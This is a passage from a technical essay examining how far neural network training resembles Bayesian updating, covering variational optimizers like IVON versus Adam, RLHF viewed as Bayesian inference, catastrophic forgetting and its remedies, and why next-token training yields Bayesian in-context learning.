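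Those intermediate distributions are partial solutions to a single update. They are not the learner's credences after some of the flips, because every step uses all ten. Extra steps don't count the flips twice, since each step shrinks the old parameters before adding the new ones. Conditionalizing again on the same ten flips, as if they were new, would wrongly give Beta(15,7).

In a neural network, g changes as q changes, so one step is not enough. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, write each step as raising the current q to the power 1 − ρ and multiplying the result by approximate likelihood terms raised to the power ρ. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, but the prior includes a flattened version of the current distribution, and a simplified approximation replaces each example's likelihood.

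Familiar optimizers follow from particular choices of family and approximation. Suppose that q is a Gaussian with a free mean m and a fixed covariance, here the identity matrix. If ℓ is the negative log of the likelihood times the prior, the rule becomes

m ← m − ρ E_q[∇ℓ(θ)],

which is gradient descent on a loss averaged over a cloud of nearby weights. Replacing that average with the gradient at the centre of the cloud, a shortcut called the delta method, leaves ordinary gradient descent. Using random batches turns it into SGD.

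The first simplification is a serious limitation because a Gaussian of fixed width has the same uncertainty after 10 flips as after 1,000, so it cannot represent how much evidence the learner has. The delta method also discards the effect of nearby weights, which would have steered the search away from narrow dips in the loss.

If the covariance can vary too, the rule also tracks curvature. With the delta method and a step size of 1, it becomes Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the Gaussian approximation is exact because the posterior is Gaussian. For a network, a single Gaussian misses any skew or separate peaks in the posterior.

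Storing a full covariance matrix is impractical, so the next step keeps one variance per weight and drops all the correlations. Khan and Rue then reach Adam by replacing the curvature with the square of the batch gradient, taking a square root, adding momentum, and using separate step sizes for the weights and their scales. The squared gradient is a poor guide to the posterior's width. Near a minimum it is mostly batch noise, so doubling the batch size roughly halves it but leaves the posterior unchanged.

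Khan and Rue call non-Bayesian solutions "crude approximations of Bayesian ones", but they say they are not claiming that these algorithms work well because the rule can generate them. They are right to be cautious, since the derivation only shows which parts of a Bayesian calculation have to be dropped to get gradient descent. For SGD, those parts include the whole record of uncertainty.

### IVON and Adam, line by line

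Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) restore some of those parts in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Their optimizer, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), maximizes the variational score over Gaussians with a separate variance for each weight. Its code is close to Adam's. The comparison below omits momentum, which both use.

| Step | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradient ĝ | at the current weights θ | at weights θ drawn from N(m, σ²) |
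| 2. Curvature estimate ĥ | ĝ² | ĝ(θ − m)/σ² |
| 3. Running average h | (1 − β)h + βĥ | the same, plus β²(h − ĥ)²/(2(h + δ)) |
| 4. New weights | θ − α(ĝ + δθ)/(√h + c) | m − α(ĝ + δm)/(h + δ) |
| 5. Variance σ² | none | 1/(N(h + δ)) |

Each operation applies to every weight separately. N is the number of training examples, α and β are step sizes, δ is the weight decay, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

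In the first line, IVON estimates the average that gradient descent skips, usually from one random draw per step. The second line uses that draw to estimate curvature. In a bowl-shaped loss, moving a weight up by some amount raises its gradient by the curvature times that amount, so multiplying the gradient by the displacement and dividing by σ² gives the curvature on average. A single estimate is noisy and can be negative, so the third line includes an extra term that keeps h + δ above zero. The fourth line is a Newton step, without the square root used in Adam.

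The fifth line computes a posterior width from the curvature. In the earlier case of 700 heads in 1,000 flips, this width matches the true posterior's standard deviation if δ is negligible.

### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. They compared IVON with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Perplexity was 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with AdamW at 125 million weights, 14.1 and 14.5 at 355 million, and 12.6 and 13.0 at 773 million. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work but chose IVON's by searching on a smaller model, which may account for part of these small gains.

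They describe the costs as nearly identical, but in their own timings IVON was about a fifth slower. It took 18.5 hours against 15.0 for the smallest model and 44.7 against 37.5 for the middle one. They suggest that the random sampling and unoptimized code may be responsible.

The gains in image recognition were clearer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 network reached 77.5 percent accuracy when the experimenters averaged predictions over 64 samples from IVON's distribution, compared with 76.6 percent with SGD and 75.2 percent with AdamW. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.022 with IVON, 0.038 with SGD and 0.066 with AdamW.

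For fine-tuning, the main tests use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), replacing AdamW with IVON raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model from 76.1 to 78.9 percent on six sets of reasoning questions and reduced calibration error from 21.8 to 17.2 percent. Averaging over ten posterior samples reduced calibration error further, to 10.6 percent, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

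*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the newer Llama-3.2-3B and included two other Bayesian methods. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around a finished AdamW solution, and BLoB learns a mean and variances during training.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
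| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |
| Laplace | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |

IVON was the most accurate of the three methods, but the other two gave better probabilities. Its overhead was under 1 percent of the time for each training step, because the update is quick when only the LoRA matrices change.

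Later work reports similar results. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) found training 0.8 to 4.2 percent slower with IVON than with AdamW, with the larger slowdown on a larger model. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), averaging eight samples left accuracy almost unchanged and lowered calibration error in every comparison with the mean weights, in one case from 18.6 to 15.6 percent. Daheim and colleagues retrained the smallest GPT-2 and again found a small advantage for IVON, at 18.0 against 18.4. A new variant reached 17.4, but needed so many more gradient calculations that it did no better than IVON with batches three times as large. None of these later tests trained a language model larger than the 773-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch.

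### How close is the result to a posterior?

Better predictions could come from a good posterior or from noise that discourages overfitting. The most direct evidence for the first explanation comes from a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a compute-intensive reference posterior. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks, but the winning entry combined five separately trained Gaussians, so the result is stronger evidence that the mixture approximates the posterior than that a single run does.

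Shen and colleagues also used IVON's variances to estimate how well the network would predict each training image had it been trained without that image, which is close to estimating a conditional credence. On ImageNet, the average of these estimates closely tracked the loss on unseen images, while a similar calculation with AdamW gave values near zero. The match is encouraging, but an accurate average does not show that the estimate for any particular image is right.

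The missing correlations are a serious problem for updating. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and the learner has measured the sum 99 times with noise of variance 1. These data determine the sum closely but not how it divides between the weights. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71 in the exact posterior, but only 0.10 in the best Gaussian without correlations. If the learner then discovers that w₁ is 1 higher than expected, conditionalization lowers the expected value of w₂ by 0.99, whereas the Gaussian without correlations leaves it unchanged. That Gaussian's forecasts of the sum would still look reasonable, with a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10, so a calibration test on familiar data could easily miss the error.

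IVON's standard prior is also chosen for convenience and is centred on zero. When developers fine-tune all the weights, the pretrained values are only the starting point of the search, and the global optimum does not depend on them. With LoRA, a correction of zero leaves the original model unchanged, so the prior favours that model. But the prior is equally wide for every trainable parameter, so it does not supply the record of evidence that pretrained weights lack. Using one task's posterior as the next task's prior would add that record. Fixing the weight decay δ also implies a prior variance of 1/(Nδ), where N is the size of the dataset. The prior therefore narrows as the dataset grows, though a prior should not depend on how much data will arrive.

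Developers also adjust how much the evidence counts. IVON's formula for the variance uses N, but Shen and colleagues sometimes substitute a larger number when fine-tuning on very small datasets, because it stabilizes training. This makes the posterior colder, in the sense of the previous section. When Cong and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama on unfamiliar college-level questions, dividing the learned variances by five raised accuracy from 41.8 to 42.9 percent with almost no change in calibration. By default, they also set the 10 percent of LoRA weights with the largest variances to zero after training, a step they describe as essential to the method's performance. These are sensible ways to improve a predictor, but the distribution used for the final predictions is no longer the one that best approximates the posterior.

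Even the starting value of h can matter. Shen and colleagues varied it while training a small network to sort images into ten classes. With the same data, raising it from 0.5 to 5 barely changed accuracy but increased calibration error from 0.007 to 0.033. At a starting value of 0.001, training failed and accuracy was 9.9 percent, no better than guessing. Yet that run had the lowest calibration error in the experiment, 0.003, so good calibration doesn't show that a network has learned anything. A network that gives every class a probability of about 10 percent is well calibrated because it is right about 10 percent of the time.

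### Can a reward be evidence?

Another common form of fine-tuning maximizes the same kind of score, but over texts instead of weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce texts with high reward. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, so the new model π maximizes

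E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for text x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β gives the variational score again, with r(x)/β in place of the log likelihood. The optimum is therefore

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π₀ as the prior and π* as the posterior. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan will succeed, and the original model answers "no" with probability 0.8 and "yes" with probability 0.2. If "yes" earns one more point of reward than "no", its probability rises to 0.40 when β is 1 and to 0.65 when β is 0.5. With no penalty, the optimal policy always answers "yes", however small the difference in reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a fault even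 if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The formula describes the optimum, which a real network may be unable to represent or may not reach. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why, during training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from π₀. The formula does predict this relationship in the simple case where rewards under the original model are Gaussian with variance v. The optimum then gains √(2v × KL) in reward, so training would show the pattern if it passed through the optima for smaller and smaller values of β.

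It is less clear what the model is supposed to have learned. Korbak and colleagues treat the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward as the evidence, and *SuperHF* (2023) describes it the same way. But developers impose that assumption rather than discovering that it is true.

The Bayesian reading is literally correct for a simple filter. If a developer discards every text that contains a curse and samples again, the remaining texts follow π₀ conditional on containing no curse. Graded rewards require imagining a reviewer who accepts each text with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). The accepted texts then follow π* exactly. With β at 0.5, this reviewer would be about 7.4 times as likely to accept "yes" as "no".

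We could explain almost any change in the model by imagining a suitable reviewer, as long as no text's probability rises by more than some fixed factor. But as with the hidden evidence in Huttegger's theorem, such an explanation may not be the right one. A real reviewer's acceptance rates would determine β. In practice developers choose it, and Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings.

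Even a real reviewer's acceptance is evidence about which texts that reviewer accepts. If reviewers prefer encouraging answers, 0.65 may be the right probability that an accepted answer is "yes". But if 0.65 is read as a credence that the business plan will succeed, that credence has more than tripled without any new information about the plan. The reward is evidence about the plan only if reviewers are more likely to accept "yes" when the plan would succeed.

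## Is catastrophic forgetting a failure of conditionalization?

A learner that conditionalizes on one dataset and then another ends with the same posterior as one that receives both at once, because its first posterior serves as the prior for the second update. Neural networks usually do much worse when data arrive in stages than when they train on all the data together. If developers train a network on task A and then only on task B, the second round of training changes weights that matter for A. Performance on A can then collapse, because the error on B does not measure it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

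A lower score on A does not by itself show a failure to conditionalize. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips, and then 30 times in the next 100. The Bayesian forecast falls from 0.70 to 0.66, which makes it slightly worse at predicting the first 1,000 flips. A learner that trained only on the last 100 flips until its error stopped falling would forecast 0.30. A network should therefore be compared with a learner that had all the data together, and any loss on A beyond that learner's comes from the way the network updates.

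### What fine-tuned language models lose

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained eight open models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English text and code. The table gives the rise in loss for five of them. Loss is the average negative log probability of the actual next token, measured here in nats (using the natural logarithm). The last column converts the rise into the typical (geometric mean) probability of that token after training, relative to its value before.

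| Model | Rise in loss (nats) | Probability of the actual token, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 32% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 53% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 70% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 90% |

The 12-billion-weight model was damaged least, but 40 million tokens is very little training for a network of that size. In a longer run with a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the damage kept growing, from 0.238 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.305 after 160 million. The damage also depends on the content of the new text. Qwen's loss rose by 0.026 nats after training on mathematics and 0.181 after training on code.

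*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay, which mixes old data into the new training set, the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replay can even help a model learn the new task from less data. In separate runs at lower learning rates, Han and colleagues found that forgetting fell by 27.7 percent in Qwen and 38.4 percent in OLMo when old data made up 1 percent of the training text.

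Developers can rarely get a model's original pretraining data (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, 2026), but a language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny model to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training. When they mixed in examples that the model had generated just before each new task, it forgot nothing. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This lowered its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge, but a penalty for changing its predictions on self-generated text prevented almost all of the loss. Jupiter-N's developers mixed both kinds of replay when they trained Nemotron 3 Super further (*Jupiter-N Technical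 Report*, 2026).

Replay approximates conditionalization by keeping the old evidence, or a simulation of it, in place of a posterior. Even a rough approximation can work. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. If each loss is an average per token, the old text would need 3,000 times the weight of the new text for every token to count equally. They gave it 10 times the weight, and this still prevented most of the forgetting. The balance matters little when a network has enough spare capacity to fit both kinds of text, but without that capacity it has to compromise. When they trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the penalty.

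Han and colleagues also traced part of the forgetting to how Adam updates the output layer. At every position, training slightly pushes down the probability of tokens that never appear in the Korean text. The gradients for these tokens are tiny but consistent, and Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which turns them into full-sized steps. Changing one Adam setting for the output layer alone, so that tiny gradients produced tiny steps, removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven models whose training was stable. From a Bayesian point of view, those weights should hardly have moved, because the old corpus had tightly constrained them and the new corpus contained almost no information about them, but Adam's running averages contained no information about the old corpus.

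### Training on one's own forecasts

A test score can fall for many reasons, including good ones, so Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting without mentioning old tasks or scores. They record a learner's predictions about the future, make many copies of it, and train each copy on k observations generated from its own forecasts. Then they average the copies' predictions. The simulated data come from the learner's own forecasts and add no new information, so training on them should not change its predictions on average.

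If Z is the learner's current state and Z′ is its state after k simulated updates, the self-consistency condition is

q(future | Z) = E[q(future | Z′)],

where "future" means everything after the k simulated observations. This is the martingale property, applied to the learner's whole forecast instead of a single event. The propensity to forget, Γₖ, is the divergence between the two sides, usually the KL divergence.

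Sanati and colleagues prove that Γₖ is zero for an exact Bayesian learner. For a single observation x and a hypothesis θ, the central step is

Σₓ q(x) × [p(x | θ) q(θ) / q(x)] = q(θ).

The expression in brackets is the posterior probability of θ after x. Averaging over the learner's own forecasts q(x) cancels the denominator, and the likelihoods add up to 1, which leaves the prior. The proof assumes that each update follows Bayes' theorem exactly, that the learner's current state contains everything from the past that its forecasts need, and that its forecast of the whole future is the posterior-weighted average of the forecasts under each hypothesis. The other assumptions are technical, such as finite likelihoods and integrals that can be taken in either order. The model doesn't have to be true, because the simulated data come from the learner, so even a Bayesian with a terrible model passes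 the test.

A learner that never updates also scores zero. Sanati and colleagues ask whether exact Bayesian updating is the only non-trivial rule that avoids forgetting. It doesn't seem to be, at least if conditionalizing means using all of one's evidence, because a learner that conditionalizes on every second coin flip and ignores the others is also perfectly self-consistent. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a learner conditionalizes, but a score above zero is more informative because it means that the learner's updates don't fit its forecasts.

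### Two heads in a row

The coin example shows how a learner can fail this test while making sensible forecasts. After 7 heads in 10 flips, an exact Bayesian with the posterior Beta(8,4) and a learner that keeps only a point estimate of the bias both forecast heads with probability 2/3. The point estimator treats 2/3 as the coin's true bias, so it forecasts future flips as independent. It also keeps a count of the flips and uses the correct step size when it updates.

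Each learner now assigns a probability to flips 12 and 13 both landing heads, before and after training on a simulated flip 11. Before the simulated flip, the point estimator assigns 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.4444. The Bayesian assigns 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.4615, because a head on flip 12 would be evidence that the coin favours heads.

| Learner | Before | After a simulated head | After a simulated tail | Average after |
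|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimator | 0.4444 | 0.4793 | 0.3787 | 0.4458 |
| Exact Bayesian | 0.4615 | 0.4945 | 0.3956 | 0.4615 |

The averages use the learners' own probabilities, 2/3 for a head and 1/3 for a tail. Both learners' forecasts for any single later flip average 2/3, so testing only single-flip forecasts would not reveal the difference. The point estimator fails on pairs of flips because the average of its squared forecasts exceeds the square of their average whenever an update changes the forecast.

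"Forgetting" is an odd word for this failure. The point estimator has lost none of its data, and its forecast of the next flip always agrees with the Bayesian's. If it keeps simulating flips, its average probability of two heads rises to 0.4522 after ten flips and eventually approaches the right answer, 0.4615, because the simulation restores the uncertainty that the point estimate left out.

With a constant step size of 0.1, which is closer to how developers train networks, the learner does forget. The average probability of two heads is 0.4467 after one simulated flip. As the simulation continues, about two thirds of the copies of the learner become sure of heads and the rest become sure of tails, so this average approaches 0.667. Generative models often deteriorate in a similar way when developers train them on their own output. Sanati and colleagues call their explanation of this "tautological",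 since they define forgetting as any average change in predictions after such training. The coin example adds a mechanism, the drift towards certainty, but it also shows that drift in a single run isn't enough to establish forgetting. An exact Bayesian that mistook its own simulated flips for real ones would also drift, and would settle on a bias that varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.13 around 2/3, though its average prediction over many runs would stay the same.

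Sanati and colleagues measured the effect in real networks, using up to 40 simulated updates. They trained small networks to fit 40 noisy points on a curve, to separate two classes of points, and to generate new points. The propensity to forget stayed above zero in all three tasks, although the data came from one unchanging source. When they introduced the two classes one at a time, the propensity rose sharply at the switch. They also gave four observations to three linear regression learners in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner reached the same posterior every time, but the results depended on the order for a learner trained by gradient descent and for a variational learner with no correlations between weights.

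On a standard set of small photographs, the two most accurate network designs also had the highest propensity to forget, and in the smaller experiments training was often most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting. Gradient descent has to change a network substantially to fit new data, and learning quickly seems to require some inconsistency. These results are good evidence that ordinary training departs from conditionalization even when the task doesn't change, but the measure doesn't distinguish a network that has lost old information from one that never represented its uncertainty.

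### Carrying the posterior forward

If the missing posterior is the problem, an obvious remedy is to store an approximate one and use it as the prior for the next task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, begin from Bayes' theorem for two datasets, A and B:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

Everything the learner needs from A is in the second term. (Their version has p(B) in the last term, which *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) corrects, crediting Ferenc Huszár. The term doesn't depend on the weights, so the correction does not change the training.) Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), approximates p(θ | A) by a Gaussian centred on the weights θ_A that the network learned from A. Training on B then minimizes

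L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on B. Each weight is on a spring that pulls it back to its old value. The stiffness of the spring, Fᵢ, is the Fisher information, which estimates from squared gradients how sharply the old loss curves along that weight. The factor λ sets the overall importance of the old task.

For the coin that landed heads on 700 of 1,000 flips and then on 30 of the next 100, F is about 4,762 and λ should be 1. EWC then gives a bias of 0.666, close to the 0.664 from fitting all 1,100 flips together.

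Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. A network trained with plain SGD quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally strongly to its old value protected the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly, while EWC let it learn both. In a sequence of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, and an agent with it learned several. The Atari result does not come from Bayes' theorem alone, because the agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and the experimenters tuned λ by search.

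With three or more tasks, the original version no longer follows the theorem, because it adds a separate spring for every earlier task, centred on the network's weights at the end of that task. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that this can count early data twice, since the weights after the second task already reflect the first. Suppose three tasks supply equally reliable measurements a, b and c of one weight. The Bayesian estimate is their average. With separate springs, the estimate is a/2 + b/6 + c/3, so the first task counts three times as much as the second. A single spring, centred on the latest weights and with the stiffnesses added together, gives the Bayesian estimate.

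Variational continual learning (VCL) keeps a distribution throughout. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, apply the variational objective from the previous section to each new dataset Dₜ, with the last approximate posterior in place of the prior:

qₜ = the q that minimizes KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁(θ) p(Dₜ | θ)/Zₜ),

where Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is exact if the true posterior belongs to the chosen family after every task. For a neural network it does not, and each approximation starts from the errors of the one before. To limit the damage, Nguyen and colleagues also store a few examples from each task, called a coreset, and update on them last.

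After ten scrambled-digit tasks, VCL averaged 90 percent accuracy and EWC averaged 84 percent. Storing 200 examples per task raised VCL's accuracy to 93 percent, and storing 5,000 raised it to 95.5 percent. These gains imply that the approximate posterior had lost some relevant information.

Both methods usually ignore correlations between weights, which can make them too rigid as well as too forgetful. In the earlier example of a model that outputs w₁ + w₂, the old data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 under the exact posterior, but 0.14 under the best Gaussian without correlations. That Gaussian would strongly penalize changing the difference to fit a new task, even though the change would not harm performance on the old one.

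EWC's penalty also approximates the old loss well only near the old weights. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to worry about such local approximations. Su and Zhang measured how small changes in a language model's weights affected its preference for the right answer to individual questions. A linear model predicted these effects almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.974 in their main tests, but five attempts to predict which facts the language model would forget failed. In one language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model. They did not test EWC, whose penalty is quadratic, but it also has to extrapolate from small weight changes to large ones.

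There is a practical obstacle too. Estimating F requires the old data, which is why Han and colleagues left EWC out of their comparison.

### Better posteriors did not solve the problem

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, asked whether poor approximations caused the forgetting. They gave a network with ten hidden units five simple tasks, each to separate two classes of points on a plane. For the first task, they sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the reference method in the dispute over cold posteriors. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, used it as the prior for the second task, and repeated the procedure for the remaining tasks.

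The network still forgot, and it did no better than VCL with its single Gaussian. Weights that solved every task did exist, since HMC on all five tasks together reached 100 percent accuracy. A version of VCL with a separate output layer for each task did much better. Kessler and colleagues conclude that in such systems the separate output layers, not the posterior, preserve most of the old knowledge.

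They attribute the forgetting to the step of fitting a density to the samples. Their checks indicated that the HMC runs had converged, and samples from the fitted mixture predicted the current task as well as the original samples did. But the mixture gave too little probability to regions of weight space that later tasks needed. The coin example has the same problem on a small scale. Its posterior after ten flips, Beta(8,4), gives a bias below 0.2 a probability of about 1 in 4,300, so a set of 1,000 samples would probably contain none. A density fitted to those samples could be badly wrong in that region without affecting current forecasts, and the error would matter only if later flips came up mostly tails. A network's weight space has many more such regions. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to pass a posterior from one task to the next, but it doesn't show how well a network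 that conditionalized exactly would do.

Kessler and colleagues also describe a case in which exact inference does not help. A learner assumes that all its data scatter around one fixed mean, but the 110 observations from the first task scatter around −1 and the next 110, from the second task, around +1. The exact posterior mean ends near 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82, which is a worse estimate for the first task than for the second. They call this forgetting, and they argue that a similar imbalance between tasks can cause forgetting in Bayesian neural networks, under simplifying assumptions about the loss and the weights.

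This learner has forgotten nothing by Sanati and colleagues' definition, which measures consistency. The other paper measures errors on the old task, so the two do not really disagree. Every observation still has its full weight in the posterior, and presenting the tasks in the opposite order would give the same result. The learner conditionalizes perfectly, but its model can represent only one mean. Marek and colleagues' saturated 6-million-weight model may be in a similar position, because training on English and Spanish together would also have forced it to compromise.

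Kessler and colleagues recommend modelling the sequence of tasks explicitly instead of seeking better posteriors over weights. Their method keeps a distribution over a typical representation of each class, along with 200 stored examples per task. On a test where a network had to learn the ten digits two at a time and then tell all ten apart, the method reached 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.0 percent for VCL and 53.0 percent for VCL with a coreset.

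### When old data should count for less

A learner may also have good reason to think that the world has changed. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) notes that ordinary Bayesian updating adapts slowly in a changing environment and can become confident in the wrong answer. This happens because ordinary updating assumes that nothing changes. A learner that gives some credence to change can discount old data just by conditionalizing.

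Suppose there is a probability of 1/2 that, after the first ten flips, someone swapped the coin for another that is equally likely to have any bias. The next three flips all land tails. A learner certain that there was no swap now forecasts heads with probability 8/15, or 0.53. A learner that allows for a swap now gives it a probability of 0.82, and forecasts heads with probability only 0.26. If an experimenter scored both forecasts on the original ten flips, the second learner would seem to have forgotten more. But it has kept the old evidence, and still gives a probability of 0.64 that the original coin would land heads if someone flipped it again. Its forecast for the next flip is lower because it judges that the old evidence probably concerns a different coin.

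Discounting everything old at a fixed rate takes less computation. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (2012) uses a forgetting factor that ranges from 1, which gives ordinary Bayesian updating, to 0, which discards the history. A constant step size in gradient descent has a similar effect, and it can be the exact Bayesian rule. For example, if a quantity drifts by small Gaussian steps, the step size of the Kalman filter settles at a constant. A step size of 0.1 is right when the variance of each drift is about 1.1 percent of the variance of the measurement noise. But Nassar and colleagues point out that fixed discounting fails when old conditions return, so their method selects which past observations to use.

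This defence hardly applies to the language models that Han and colleagues trained on Korean, because English had not changed. A conditionalizer that now expected mostly Korean would be surprised by the start of an English document, but it would soon recognize the language and predict the rest as well as before. If its credence that a document would be in English had fallen from 1/2 to 1/1,000, its total loss on an English document would rise by about 6.2 nats, or 0.006 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Qwen's loss on English rose by 0.629 nats per token, about a hundred times as much. Limited capacity can't explain most of that increase either, because the change to Adam's setting removed 68 percent of it while Qwen learned Korean slightly better.

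## Why might next-token prediction produce Bayesian learning in context?

In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so it can't overwrite old knowledge as fine-tuning does. But developers train a language model only to predict the next token, without instructing it to treat the examples in a prompt as evidence. The main reason to expect Bayesian behaviour anyway is a short proof about the training loss.

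### Learning from millions of coins

Suppose a developer draws a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, flips it eleven times and records the results. The developer repeats this with millions of new coins and trains a network to predict each flip from the earlier flips of the same coin. The network never receives the biases. The penalty for each prediction is its log loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

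About one record in 1,320 begins with any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails, and two thirds of those records continue with another head. The forecast with the lowest average penalty on these records is 2/3, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads. This happens without anyone applying Bayes' theorem, because coins that favour heads produce such a sequence more often than coins that favour tails. Among these records, the coins' biases therefore already occur in their posterior proportions.

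Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove the general result. Let P(θ) be the prior probability of a task θ, such as a coin with a certain bias, and let P(x | θ) be the probability that the task produces the whole sequence x. The training sequences then follow the mixture

P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ).

If a predictor gives each sequence the probability q(x), its expected log loss is

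−Σₓ P(x) log q(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q).

The entropy H(P) depends only on the data, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals P. The best predictor is therefore the mixture itself. Dividing the mixture's probability for the first t items by its probability for the first t − 1 gives its forecast of item t:

P(x_t | earlier items) = Σ_θ P(θ | earlier items) P(x_t | θ, earlier items).

The posterior predictive distribution minimizes the expected next-token loss. A network that reaches this minimum must reproduce that distribution with fixed weights, so it has to adapt to each new task from the tokens in its context.

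The proof also bounds the predictor's extra loss from not knowing the task. Since P(x) is at least P(θ)P(x | θ), the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows θ by at most log(1/P(θ)). If there are only two possible coins and they are equally likely, the extra loss is at most one bit in total, however long the sequence.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, one that carries a memory from each item to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. Plotted in two dimensions, its memory states formed a lattice much like the one in the exact solution, which has a point for each possible count of heads and tails. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, extended the comparison to other prediction tasks and to simple gambling problems. They found that trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike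 and that one could approximately simulate the other's computation. The simulation result provides some evidence about the mechanism, which similar behavior alone can't.

The same idea has become a practical statistical method. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, generate artificial datasets from a prior and train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a missing value in each. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. They prove that its training loss equals its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive, plus a constant. With a Gaussian process prior, for which the exact answers are known, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. With a more complicated prior with no exact solution, it came closer to the posterior predictive than two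 standard approximations and was at least 200 times faster than either.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match in a problem where the task is itself a prior. The developers chose two, five or ten possible priors at random, and the trained transformer's estimates stayed close to those of the exact Bayesian estimator.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof describes the minimum of the loss. To reach it, a network needs the capacity to represent the posterior predictive, enough training sequences to reveal the mixture, and an optimizer that finds the best weights. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

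Even a network very close to the minimum can make bad forecasts after unusual prompts, because the loss is an average over the training sequences. Suppose its forecasts diverge from the correct ones by one nat after a kind of prompt that occurs once in a million sequences. Correcting this would lower the average loss by only a millionth of a nat. If a kind of prompt never occurs in training, the loss doesn't constrain the forecasts after it. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than any in the training data, where accuracy depends on how the network generalizes.

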